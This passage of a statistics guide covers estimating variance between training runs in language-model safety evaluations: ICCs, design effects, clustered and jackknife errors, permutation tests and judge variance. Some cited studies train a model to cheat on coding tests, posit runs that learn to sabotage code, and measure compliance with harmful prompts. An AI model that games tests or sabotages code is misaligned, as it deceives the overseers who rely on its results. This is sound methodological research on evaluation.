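Hagmann and colleagues conclude that the regularisation setting matters and that the seeds' contribution is negligible, but they base the conclusion about seeds on response-level shares of the variance. On ROUGE-1, the seed variance of 0.00012 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.1 points on the usual 100-point scale, more than three times the 0.32 points by which the best run beat the best baseline. Their model also gives a seed number the same effect under all six combinations of settings. Anything specific to one of the 30 runs goes into the residual, so a separate term for each run would better measure the effect of retraining.

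Their reliability coefficient is an ICC with the articles as the groups, and it equals the one in the first row of the table. Like the ICC that Mustahsan and colleagues used, it rises when the articles differ more in difficulty, even if the runs don't agree any more closely.

A Bayesian multilevel model starts from a prior distribution for each variance component and updates it with the data. This gives a distribution for the standard deviation between runs, which cannot go below zero. With five runs, the prior has a large influence. In the example, a prior that treats every standard deviation as equally plausible gives a median of 3.7 points and a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 14. A prior that makes values much above 5 points unlikely (the positive half of a normal distribution with a scale of 5) gives a median of 3.1 and an interval of about 0.5 to 8. Earlier experiments with similar recipes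 are the best source for such a prior. Bayesian intervals can also be computed for designs that have no simple exact interval. *Comparison of confidence interval methods for an intra-class correlation coefficient (ICC)* (Ionan, Polley and colleagues, 2014) compares a Bayesian interval with two other kinds for studies in which the same raters assess everything.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

The example treats complying and refusing as the numbers 1 and 0. This puts the ICC on the probability scale, where a run effect adds or subtracts percentage points. A multilevel logistic regression works instead with the log-odds, or logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and each run shifts the logit up or down. Such a model has no separate residual variance, because *p* alone fixes the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. Statisticians get around this by imagining a continuous tendency behind each response, with the model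 complying whenever the tendency crosses a threshold. If the tendency follows a logistic distribution, its variance is π²/3, or about 3.29, and

ICC (logit scale) = *V*(run) / (*V*(run) + π²/3)

Near a rate of 0.772, a shift of one logit changes the rate by about *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.176. The standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs is therefore about 0.163 on the logit scale. The variance between runs is 0.0265, so the ICC is 0.0265/(0.0265 + 3.29), or about 0.008. On the probability scale, the ICC for the same runs was 0.0047.

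The two scales give increasingly different ICCs as the compliance rate approaches 0% or 100%. If a recipe produced models that complied with 2% of requests and its runs still varied by 0.163 logits, the ICC would still be 0.008 on the logit scale but 0.0005 on the probability scale, because the runs would differ by only 0.3 percentage points. The probability scale suits error bars on a harmful-response rate, while the logit scale is better for comparing the stability of recipes with very different average rates. A paper should state which scale it used.

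If the rate is exactly 0% in every run, MSB and MSW are both zero and the ICC is undefined. Lanyon and colleagues have empty cells in their results for a similar reason, because a method's accuracy on the forgotten data did not vary. They also warn that normal intervals can fail for proportions near 0 or 1, and suggest an arcsine transformation or a Wilson interval. The arcsine of √*p* has a sampling variance of about 1/(4*n*) whatever the rate, so a run at 2% and a run at 50% have about the same noise. A Wilson interval contains the rates compatible with the data and never extends below zero. For a model that complied with none of 440 requests, the usual formula would give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval goes up to 0.9%, although it describes only that one model.

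### Prompts that every run shares

The calculation so far assumed that each run had its own prompts. Safety benchmarks almost always give every model the same ones, and then the one-way formula subtracts too much noise. With shared prompts, the variance between run scores is

*V*(run) + [*V*(run × item) + *V*(residual)] / *n*

When every run answers the same prompts, item difficulty cancels out of the differences between run means, as it did for Reveron-Fonseca's maps. It still adds to the mean square within runs (MSW), because responses within a run vary partly with the prompt. The one-way formula subtracts MSW, so it underestimates the variance between runs by *V*(item)/*n*, where *n* is the number of responses per run.

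Knopov and Shvai showed how large the error can be with the 25 MultiBERTs, using one fine-tuning seed for each. On SST-2, 872 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, the usual binomial formula *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* gives 3.6 times the variance they observed between runs. On MNLI, a larger test of whether one sentence follows from another, it gives 2.9 times. The formula fails because the models agreed too often, with all 25 correctly labelling the same 82% of the SST-2 sentences. A one-way analysis of these scores would give an *F* of about 0.28 and a negative ICC. With 25 independent groups, an *F* that low would occur by chance less than once in a thousand. It is a sign that the one-way model is wrong, not that retraining makes no difference.

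The remedy is a crossed model with one term for the run and another for the item. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* recommends this two-way design whenever the same raters measure everyone, and here the shared prompts correspond to the raters. The analyst subtracts each item's average and each run's average from the responses and uses the mean square of the residuals in place of MSW.

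Suppose the five runs in the example used the same prompts and their responses to a given prompt correlated at 0.70, as on SST-2. Item difficulty would then account for 70% of MSW.

| | One-way model | Crossed model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise mean square | 0.175 | 0.053 |
| *F* | 3.06 | 10.2 |
| Score-level ICC | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 95% interval for that standard deviation | 0.6 to 10 points | 1.8 to 10 points |

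Switching from the one-way to the crossed analysis matters more when runs differ less. If the true standard deviation between runs were 1 point, the one-way *F* would average about 0.55, and the team would usually find no run effect, however many runs it trained. The crossed *F* would average about 1.8, so the team could detect the effect with a moderate number of runs. The switch barely moves the upper end of the interval in the table, because that end depends on having only five runs.

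How much of the variance between runs counts as real depends on the claim. Knopov and Shvai separate two estimands, or quantities a study might estimate. The first is the difference between two methods on this test set. Given the test set, the runs are independent repeats of one experiment, so the observed variance of their scores (0.00122 in the example) needs no correction for items. The second is the difference over the population the items came from. One method may suit these items better, and that advantage doesn't shrink with more runs or show up in the variance between them. To allow for it, a team has to resample the items or draw new ones. The team can't tell from either step whether the benchmark itself was a good choice, and needs several benchmarks to find out.

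Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, for 64 passes through the data each time, and tested every copy on the same 10,000 pictures. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.149 percentage points. He then split the pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so most of their advantage on the first half was specific to those pictures.

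To estimate how much the models would differ on unlimited new pictures, Jordan uses the formula

true variance = *n*/(*n* − 1) × [variance of the score − (1/*n*²) × sum of the items' variances]

An item's variance is the variance, across runs, of whether the model gets that item wrong. The subtracted part is the variance the scores would have if a run's errors on different items were independent. Any excess means that some runs are worse on items in general, and Jordan proves that the true variance equals the average covariance between errors on two randomly chosen items. With *r* − 1 in the denominator of each variance, the formula is algebraically identical to the crossed model's estimate of *V*(run). For the 64-pass classifier, it gives a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

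Safety researchers' own runs may not be this similar. After only 4 passes through the training data, the same classifier had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points, close to the 0.56 on the test set. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task, the smaller one had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set but a true standard deviation of only 0.21, while the larger one had 2.24 and 2.08. The true variance was also at least six times higher on three image sets that differed in kind from the training data. Jailbreak prompts are often unlike anything in a model's safety training, so the true variance of scores on them may well be high too.

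A formula cannot replace the repeated runs either. Jordan shows that in two-way classification, the variance in test-set accuracy between runs should be at least the error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test examples, if the models are calibrated as a group. This means that when 70% of the copies choose an answer, it is right 70% of the time. The formula predicted the variance very well on 511 image tasks. On SST-2, it gives a standard deviation of at least 0.68 points, but Knopov and Shvai observed 0.49.

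### Runs that do not follow a normal distribution

The exact interval is valid only if the run effects are normally distributed. Five runs are too few to confirm this, but a thousand are enough to check it. Knopov and Shvai examined 1,000 small image classifiers trained from one recipe and found a long lower tail. A tenth of the runs were at least 2 points below the median, and the worst was 8 points below. With tails that heavy, a variance estimated from five runs is about 1.8 times as uncertain as normal theory implies, so the interval for the ICC is too narrow.

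Runs may also fall into two clusters. Suppose half of all runs comply with 70% of harmful requests and half with 84%. The standard deviation is 7 points, and the ICC is the same as for a bell curve with that standard deviation, but every run is 7 points from the average of 77%. An experiment with five runs has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing them all from the same cluster, in which case it would find almost no variation between runs. The ICC cannot show the clusters, but a plot of the individual run scores often would, and it takes little space.

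A single run can decide the result. Without the run that scored 0.82, the constructed example (with separate prompts) has an *F* of 1.6 and an ICC of 0.0014, which is compatible with no run effect. If that run had scored 0.95 instead, the ICC would be 0.045. Recomputing the coefficient with each run left out in turn shows whether the result depends on one run. Such dependence does not justify deleting the unusual run unless the team finds a fault that would have made it retrain the model anyway. A recipe that occasionally produces a much more harmful model has a safety problem, which would not be visible in the other four runs.

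*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) covers outright failures in repeated runs of AI agents. A run can finish without a genuine attempt at the task, for example by using the wrong specialist model. According to the paper, this makes a one-way ICC misleading on its own, so the paper adds a two-part, or hurdle, analysis. The first part measures how much runs vary in whether they make a genuine attempt, as a fraction of 0.25, the maximum variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The second measures the variance of scores among genuine attempts. Selecting runs by their outcome can bias this second variance, so the paper also reports it without the selection.

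The same split suits a dangerous behaviour that only a few training runs acquire. Suppose one run in 20 learns to sabotage code in half of its tasks and the others never do. The true response-level ICC is about 0.49, which is very high, but 77% of five-run experiments would include no such run, so all their scores would be zero. Knopov and Shvai make the same point about rare failed runs, and treat their frequency as a separate quantity to estimate. If a behaviour appears in none of five runs, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of runs that have it is 45%.

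## Deciding whether the grouping must be modelled

Ignoring the groups can produce too many false positives even when the ICC is very small. A common rule of thumb is to ignore them if the ICC is below 0.05, or sometimes 0.10. The response-level ICC in the five-run example was only 0.0047, so a team that followed this rule would pool the responses from all five runs and report false positives about five times as often as it intended.

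### The design effect

Suppose a model gives *m* responses, each with variance *σ*², and any two of them correlate at the ICC. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *m*². There are *m* variances of *σ*² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ICC × *σ*², so

variance of the average = (*σ*²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC]

The first factor is the usual formula for independent responses, and the second is the design effect, a term from survey research that Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965) made standard. Economists call it the Moulton factor. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that the amount by which it exceeds 1 is proportional to group size, so even a tiny correlation can cause large errors when groups are large.

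With 440 responses per run, the example's design effect is 1 + 439 × 0.00466, or about 3.05. A run's 440 responses therefore provide as much information about the recipe as 144 independent responses would.

Suppose a team trains one model with a safety intervention and one without, and the intervention does nothing. The usual formula gives the difference between their scores a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% margin of ±5.5 points. The true standard deviation of the difference is 2.8 multiplied by the square root of 3.05, or 4.9 points, so the margin should be ±9.7. If the team treats any gap above 5.5 points as significant, its false positive rate is 26% instead of the intended 5%.

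Training more models does not lower that rate if the team still pools the responses, because the true and assumed standard errors shrink together, and using more prompts per model raises it.

Even the ±9.7-point margin is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the variance between runs were known. If the variance is estimated from five earlier runs, the margin should use the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, which widens it to ±13.7 points.

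### Rules of thumb for ignoring the groups

The thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 come from research on people in schools, clinics and workplaces. Joop Hox's multilevel textbooks list ICCs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 as small, medium and large. These labels describe size, but readers can easily take "small" to mean "safe to ignore". No ICC threshold is safe unless it also accounts for group size, because the design effect depends on both. The table gives the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test that ignores the groups.

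| Response-level ICC | 25 responses per group | 440 per group | 10,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0047 | 6% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 68% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 29% | 77% | 95% |

The thresholds are too lenient even for a school class of 25, and useless for a safety benchmark. Musca and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion by simulating experiments in which everyone in a group received the same treatment. Analyses that ignored the groups produced far too many false positives.

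Under another rule, often traced to a 1995 paper by Muthén and Satorra, researchers can ignore groups if the design effect is below 2. This rule accounts for group size, but a design effect of 2 still raises the false-positive rate to 17%. With 440 responses per run, the rate stays under 6% only if the response-level ICC is below about 0.0002. At the example's compliance rate, the standard deviation between runs would then have to be below about 0.6 percentage points.

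The familiar thresholds work much better for the score-level ICC, which already accounts for the number of responses. A score-level ICC of 0.05 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 5.6%, and one of 0.10 corresponds to 6.3%. But it is hard to show that the coefficient is that low. In the five-run example, the estimate was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.96.

### Clustering by design

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision should depend on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatment, not on a correlation. An error bar describes how much the estimate would have varied if the sampling or the assignment had turned out differently. If researchers sample individuals at random from the whole population and randomise each one separately, the groups play no part in either step, so the error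 bar can ignore them, however strongly members of a group resemble one another. If researchers sample whole groups, or give everyone in a group the same treatment, the error bar needs to allow for the grouping.

They illustrate this with the earnings of 2.6 million people in the 2000 US census, using each state (plus Washington DC and Puerto Rico) as a cluster. For the effect of attending college, the ordinary standard error is 0.0012, the clustered one is 0.0269, and their own method gives 0.0035. The clustered figure is far too large because its formula assumes that the sample contains only a few of many states, when it contains all of them.

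A small correlation can also mislead. In a 2017 version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues simulated 100 groups in which a treatment raised the outcome in half the groups and lowered it in the others. The correlation within groups was only 0.001 for both the treatment and the residuals, so the Moulton formula implied almost no adjustment. Yet the standard error was 0.100 with clustering and 0.004 without it. The smaller standard error was right for a claim about those 100 groups, but the larger one would have been right if they had been a sample from 1,000 groups. A researcher could not tell from the data which case applied.

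By this argument, most claims about training methods require an adjustment for runs. The intervention applies to a whole training run, so all the responses from that run share the same treatment. The runs are also a tiny sample of those the recipe could have produced, as the conventional clustered formula assumes. The correction proposed by Abadie and colleagues would make little difference here, and it requires treatments that vary within groups.

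A buyer choosing between two released models doesn't need to allow for run-to-run variation, because those two models are the whole population of interest. In an experiment that adds a safety reminder to half the prompts given to each model, each model's general tendency to comply cancels out of the comparison. The analysis must still adjust for runs if the claim is about the reminder's effect on future models trained with the same recipe, because the reminder may work better on some runs than on others.

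MacKinnon and colleagues use the traditional approach, which starts from a statistical model of the correlations, but they too conclude that researchers should never cluster at a finer level than the one at which they assigned the treatment. This rule matters when fine-tuned models share a base model. Suppose a team adds safety data during pretraining, trains one base model with the data and one without, and fine-tunes each ten times. The experiment has two units, not twenty, because the team assigned the treatment to the pretraining runs.

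The guide also warns against testing for a group effect and then ignoring the groups if the test finds nothing. If runs differed by the example's 2.9 points, the *F* test would miss the difference in 46% of five-run experiments with separate prompts. Teams that missed it and then pooled their responses across runs would have a false-positive rate far above 5%.

Adjusting for runs when they do not differ widens the error bar unnecessarily. With two runs per arm, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 4.30. A team may well consider that increase large, but the same few runs cannot show that the adjustment is unnecessary. The ICC is useful for predicting how much the adjustment will matter, but whether to make it depends on the design and the claim.

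### Choosing a test

The table compares the main options for an experiment with the same number of runs in each arm. It gives the false-positive rates of nominal 5% tests, assuming that run scores are normally distributed and equally variable in both arms. The rate for pooling is based on the design effect of 3.05 from the example.

| Analysis | Two runs per arm | Five runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
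| Pool all responses | 26% | 26% |
| Bootstrap over runs, percentile interval | 33% | about 12% |
| Standard cluster-robust errors, multiplier of 1.96 | 25% | 10% |
| Standard cluster-robust errors, *t* distribution | 12% | 7% |
| Jackknife cluster-robust errors, *t* distribution | 6% | 4% |
| *t*-test on run averages | 5% | 5% |

**A *t*-test on run averages** compares the average scores of the runs in one arm with those in the other. It needs at least two runs per arm and roughly normal run effects, and it is the only test in the table whose false-positive rate is exactly right under those assumptions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* notes that analysing averages is mathematically equivalent to using a multilevel model when the groups are the same size.

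This method is imprecise when there are few runs. If run scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, as in the example, the 95% margin on the difference between arms is about ±15 points with two runs per arm and ±5 with five. When several base models each supply one run per arm, the team should instead calculate the difference for each base model and test whether the average difference is zero.

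**Cluster-robust standard errors**, a method from economics, allow for any pattern of correlation within a run, but they work well only with many runs. The software fits an ordinary regression to all the responses, adds up the residuals within each run, and squares each total. The sum of these squares replaces the usual estimate of the noise. The totals come out too small because the regression fits each arm's average to the same runs whose scatter it is measuring. With two runs per arm, the standard version underestimates the variance by a third on average, even after its usual small-sample correction.

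The problem is worst when one arm has a single run. That run determines its arm's average exactly, so its residuals add up to zero and the formula gives the arm no run-to-run uncertainty. With five baseline runs and one intervention run, the false-positive rate is about 36%, even with the *t* distribution. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of before-and-after comparisons, where commonly used standard errors gave far too many false positives when few clusters were treated.

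A jackknife is usually better. It leaves out each run in turn, recalculates the effect, and bases the standard error on how much the answers change. Leaving out the only intervention run makes the effect impossible to estimate, which is a useful warning. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) describes a version by Hansen that sets the missing effect to zero, so it remains defined in this case and never underestimates the variance on average. The standard error is then at least about as large as the effect, so an experiment with one intervention run can never produce a significant result.

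*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) combines the jackknife with the wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by reversing the signs of all the residuals in randomly chosen clusters. The paper's simulations suggest that these methods can be much more reliable than older ones when there are few clusters. But two runs per arm allow only 16 patterns of signs, too few for a meaningful 5% test.

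**A mixed model with a Kenward–Roger correction** includes random effects for runs and items. The correction enlarges the standard error to reflect uncertainty about the variance components and adjusts the degrees of freedom. In a balanced experiment, the model normally gives the same answer as the *t*-test on run averages. It is more useful when runs have different numbers of responses, or when the team wants to generalise to new prompts as well as new runs.

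Its main danger with few runs is an estimated run variance of zero. With two runs per arm and the example's variances, this would happen in 28% of experiments. Some software then effectively drops the run term and calculates the degrees of freedom from the hundreds of responses, which makes the analysis the same as the pooled one. The only sign of this is a warning about a "singular" or "boundary" fit. A team that sees this warning should go back to the run averages.

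**A bootstrap over runs and then items** draws runs with replacement within each arm, then items with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats the process thousands of times. If all the runs answered the same prompts, every run should use the same draw of items in each repetition. The method needs no formula for the variance and suits unusual metrics, but it can only reflect variation present in the original runs.

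With two runs per arm, a 95% percentile interval that resamples only the runs extends from the smallest to the largest difference between a run in one arm and a run in the other. It excludes zero whenever both runs in one arm score higher than both runs in the other, which happens by chance one time in three if the intervention does nothing. Resampling items as well widens the interval, but only slightly on a long benchmark. With five runs per arm, the bootstrap still underestimates the variance between runs by a fifth.

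Drawing from both arms together creates another problem, because some draws contain no intervention runs. With five baseline runs and one intervention run, this happens in a third of the draws.

A permutation test does not assume normality. Its *p*-value is how often a random relabelling of the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. With two runs per arm, the four runs can be divided between the arms in six ways, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 0.33. The minimum is 0.10 with three runs per arm and 0.03 with four, so a test at the 5% level needs at least four runs per arm.

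*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* is more pessimistic than the table. It recommends about 20 models for multilevel analysis and calls all clustered methods highly unreliable with fewer than five. That caution is sensible for a few models from different companies. But for repeated runs of the same two recipes, the *t*-test on run averages keeps its intended false-positive rate with only four runs in total, provided the run scores are close to normal. With so few runs, it will miss most effects of a realistic size.

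### What evaluation error bars include

Miller (2024) brought clustered standard errors to language-model evaluation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where each cluster is a group of related questions. For example, reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong.

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an infinite population of questions. A model's score on question *i* is *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is its average score on that question and *ε*ᵢ is the randomness in one answer. The clustered formula adds the covariances between questions in the same group. In Miller's tests of Anthropic models, clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, 1.10 on RACE-H and 1.88 on MGSM. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 1.2 and 3.5. The 3.05 for DROP matches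 the five-run example's design effect only by coincidence. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and its design effect implies an ICC of about 0.28 among versions of the same question.

The formula has no term for training runs because Miller holds the model fixed. It includes only variance from the questions and answers, and that variance falls towards zero as the number of independent questions grows. The error bar therefore covers the score the same model would get on other questions of the same kind.

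This is correct for Miller's main purpose, comparing two existing models, but it becomes a mistake when someone attributes the difference to how the models were trained. Miller says the framework can test hypotheses about "competing hyperparameters", among other things. This is true for settings that apply when a model generates answers, such as temperature. For a learning rate or any other training setting, the analysis also needs several training runs per setting.

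Miller's advice to analyse differences question by question makes it more important to distinguish claims about two models from claims about the training recipe. Pairing cancels shared question difficulty, so it compares the two models more precisely. In the version of the five-run example with shared prompts, it narrows the margin from ±5.5 to ±3.0 points. But the difference between two runs of the same recipe still has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so the narrower margin raises the false-positive rate for a claim about the recipe from 26% to 54%.

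Miller also calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between two models. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.9 points, two models from one recipe have true scores more than 3 points apart 46% of the time. A benchmark of that size would therefore often detect real differences that the intervention did not cause.

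Later work has mostly refined the treatment of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which gives a poor approximation for small benchmarks. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Clustered intervals were also too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group of questions had the right coverage throughout.

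That Bayesian model could treat training runs as the groups, but not with its default settings. A parameter *d* controls how similar the groups are, and the ICC equals 1/(*d* + 1). The default prior gives *d* an average of 1, or an ICC of 0.5, which is reasonable for questions about a shared passage. An ICC of 0.0047 needs a *d* of more than 200, to which the prior gives almost no probability. With only five runs, the prior would outweigh the data, and the model would estimate that compliance rates vary between runs by tens of percentage points.

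Software follows the same pattern. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a Python library that implements many of these methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Its standard table has columns for the item, the model and repeated samples of an answer, but none for the training run. If a user enters five runs as five models, the library compares them with each other but doesn't estimate how much the recipe's results vary from run to run.

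Recent applied papers also model clustering at other levels. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three commercial models for advice on personal dilemmas and compared the answers with survey data from ten countries. The ICC was 0.27 for prompts and 0.19 for countries, which the paper calls moderate clustering. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test statistic for bias towards individualism was 10.80 when all responses were treated as independent, but between 3.86 and 6.81 in statistical models with random effects for prompts and countries. The bias is still clear for these three commercial models. The paper also suggests that broader multilingual training probably contributed to Gemini's lower score, but neither ICC provides evidence about that because the study tested only one model per company.

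*GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of organising the skills of AI agents. It averages results over three runs and uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which finds significant gains on five of six test sets. The runs repeat the agent's attempts with the same underlying language models. This design suits a claim about organising skills, but a safety team could not learn about the effect of retraining from such runs.

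## Separating training runs from sampling, prompts and judges

Results reported "over five seeds" may come from querying one checkpoint five times with different sampling seeds or from training five models. The spread of the scores measures sampling noise in the first case and a mix of training and sampling noise in the second. Authors call both spreads "seed variance", so readers can easily mistake the spread from one checkpoint for evidence about retraining.

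In the five-run example with shared prompts, the noise mean square was 0.053. If 0.035 of this is variation between a model's responses to the same prompt, repeated scores from one checkpoint on 440 prompts would have a standard deviation of √(0.035/440), or 0.9 points. Scores from retrained models have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so an error bar based on the single checkpoint would be about a quarter of the right width for a claim about the recipe.

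### How the noise gets the wrong label

*SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, queried its seven models repeatedly because retraining them all from several seeds would have cost too much. The team kept the trained weights fixed and sampled five responses to each of 50 prompts. The win rate varied by only a few points, but the paper acknowledges that repeated sampling does not replace retraining.

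*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) has the opposite problem. Its team trained a defence against harmful fine-tuning twice from scratch, but sampled only one response per prompt from each model. After an attack, one model refused two of ten prompts and the other refused four. If every prompt had a 30% chance of a refusal, sampling alone would give the gap between two such scores a standard deviation of about 20 points, the same size as the observed gap, so we can't tell whether differences between the training runs contributed.

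*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports noise from both sampling and retraining. Repeated evaluations of fixed checkpoints on mathematics contests had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, and the standard deviation across three separate training runs was 0.3 points. The figure for training runs already includes some sampling noise, so retraining seems to add very little. But with only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be as high as about 1.9 points.

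Error bars can leave out variation between training runs even when a study includes several runs. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, taught a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to cheat on coding tests, which made it misbehave in unrelated situations. They tested whether first training the model on documents that present such cheating as acceptable would prevent this. They did four or five training runs per condition, but the error bars in their main chart come from resampling the evaluation responses, pooled across runs. They therefore also ran a permutation test with the training run as the unit. The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without them had 0.25 to 0.36, so the documents increased misalignment. The test gave *p* = 0.008, the smallest value possible with four runs against five.

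Sampling noise can also be mistaken for sensitivity to a prompt's wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces and paraphrases to benchmark questions, and attributed up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to these changes. They treat that share as an upper bound because they collected only one response to each version of a question. A second response to each version would have let them subtract the sampling noise.

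### Refusals that change with the sampling seed

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured sampling noise in refusals. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) were tested on 876 harmful prompts from the public AdvBench and HarmBench sets. Each model answered every prompt with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

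A prompt "flips" if its five labels at one temperature are not all the same. Depending on the model, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts flipped at temperature 0, and between 12.6% and 23.6% flipped at temperature 1. Many flips involve partial compliance. When Larsen pooled all 20 responses to each prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance was counted as refusal.

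Some flips come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to 154 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of them, which are among the model's 81 flips at that temperature. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for about 51 of the 81 flips, although prompts with identical responses may not be typical. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 such prompts. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent.

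*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used greedy decoding (temperature 0) and attributed all of the spread between its retrained models to training. Some of that spread may still be sampling noise. In Larsen's data, Llama's five greedy responses were identical for 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5's for only 18%.

Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a real risk for a single prompt but a much smaller one for a benchmark score. Llama had the highest flip rate at temperature 1, with 23.6% of prompts flipping. Even if the responses to every one of those prompts had split three to two, a compliance rate based on one response per prompt would have a standard deviation of only about 0.9 percentage points. The flips mostly cancel out because each prompt gets its own random draw.

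Retraining differs from resampling because it changes the one set of weights that answers every prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that with sampling seeds, the variance of a score is the average variance within a question divided by the number of questions. In an example with 100 questions and five samples of each, the variance of this estimate is about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate made by comparing a few whole scores. With training seeds, the formula gives only the part that Jordan subtracts, because it leaves out the correlation between errors on different questions.

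Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, but fewer did on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage. Whether retraining matters more than question-level noise therefore depends on the benchmark.

### Why one study blames the judges and another the models

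Changing the judge can change a safety score more than sampling does. Larsen had both Claude and Llama 3.1 70B label the responses from two of the models. The judges agreed on 89% of labels, but the refusal rate was 80% with Claude's labels and 87% with Llama's, a gap that more prompts or samples would not close.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied this problem with AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four commercial models each answered 36 prompts, giving 141 responses after three were excluded. Three judges labelled each response repeatedly, under several wordings of their instructions.

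| Source of variance in the average safety rating | Share |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Response being judged, within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording of the instructions × judge | 12.4% |
| Each remaining source | under 5% |

The three terms that involve a judge add up to 73%. To check whether one unusual judge accounted for this, Messing dropped each judge in turn, and the total stayed between 68% and 83%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

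These are shares of the variance of an average, and averaging over 141 responses shrinks the noise from individual responses but not the differences between judges. The variance components in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) show how strong this effect is. Five judges rated Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation benchmark. The variance between judges was 0.427 and the other components added up to 1.223, so judges account for 26% of the variance of a single rating. In a score averaged over 80 questions, the other components shrink to 0.015, and the judges' share rises to 97%. The response-level and score-level ICCs for training runs differ for the same reason.

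*When No Benchmark Exists* reached a different conclusion from Messing's. It scores models for safety without labelled answers by having an auditor model question the target model and a judge grade the conversation. The target was the largest source of variation, with a partial η² of 0.52, against 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Partial η² is a factor's sum of squares divided by that sum plus the residual, so the three values need not sum to one. As shares of the total variation, they are roughly 38% for the target, 14% for the auditor and 12% for the judge, with 36% for everything else.

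The two studies varied different things, so they don't contradict each other. The targets in *When No Benchmark Exists* were three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in a normal version and a version with its refusals removed. Such a contrast is bound to produce large differences between targets. The judges all came from the same model family, which may have made them more alike. The eight scenarios never changed, so the analysis has no term for scenarios. Messing counted each combination of prompt and response as an item, so differences between the four commercial models are part of the item variance, and the analysis cannot show how large they are.

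The results also depend on which models serve as judges and auditors. *When No Benchmark Exists* added GPT-5 to both groups, and the auditor's partial η² rose from 0.28 to 0.39 while the judge's fell from 0.25 to 0.18. Neither study's percentages should be applied to an experiment with other models or judges.

The choice of judge affects a comparison between training runs less than it affects an absolute score. A judge that is equally strict with every run does not change the differences between them, but a judge that favours the style of some models distorts those differences. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Claude rated its own answers 2.5 points above Qwen's on a ten-point scale, while Qwen rated its own slightly above Claude's. Retrained copies of one recipe probably differ much less in style, but a team needs a second judge to confirm this.

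### The ceiling on repeated sampling

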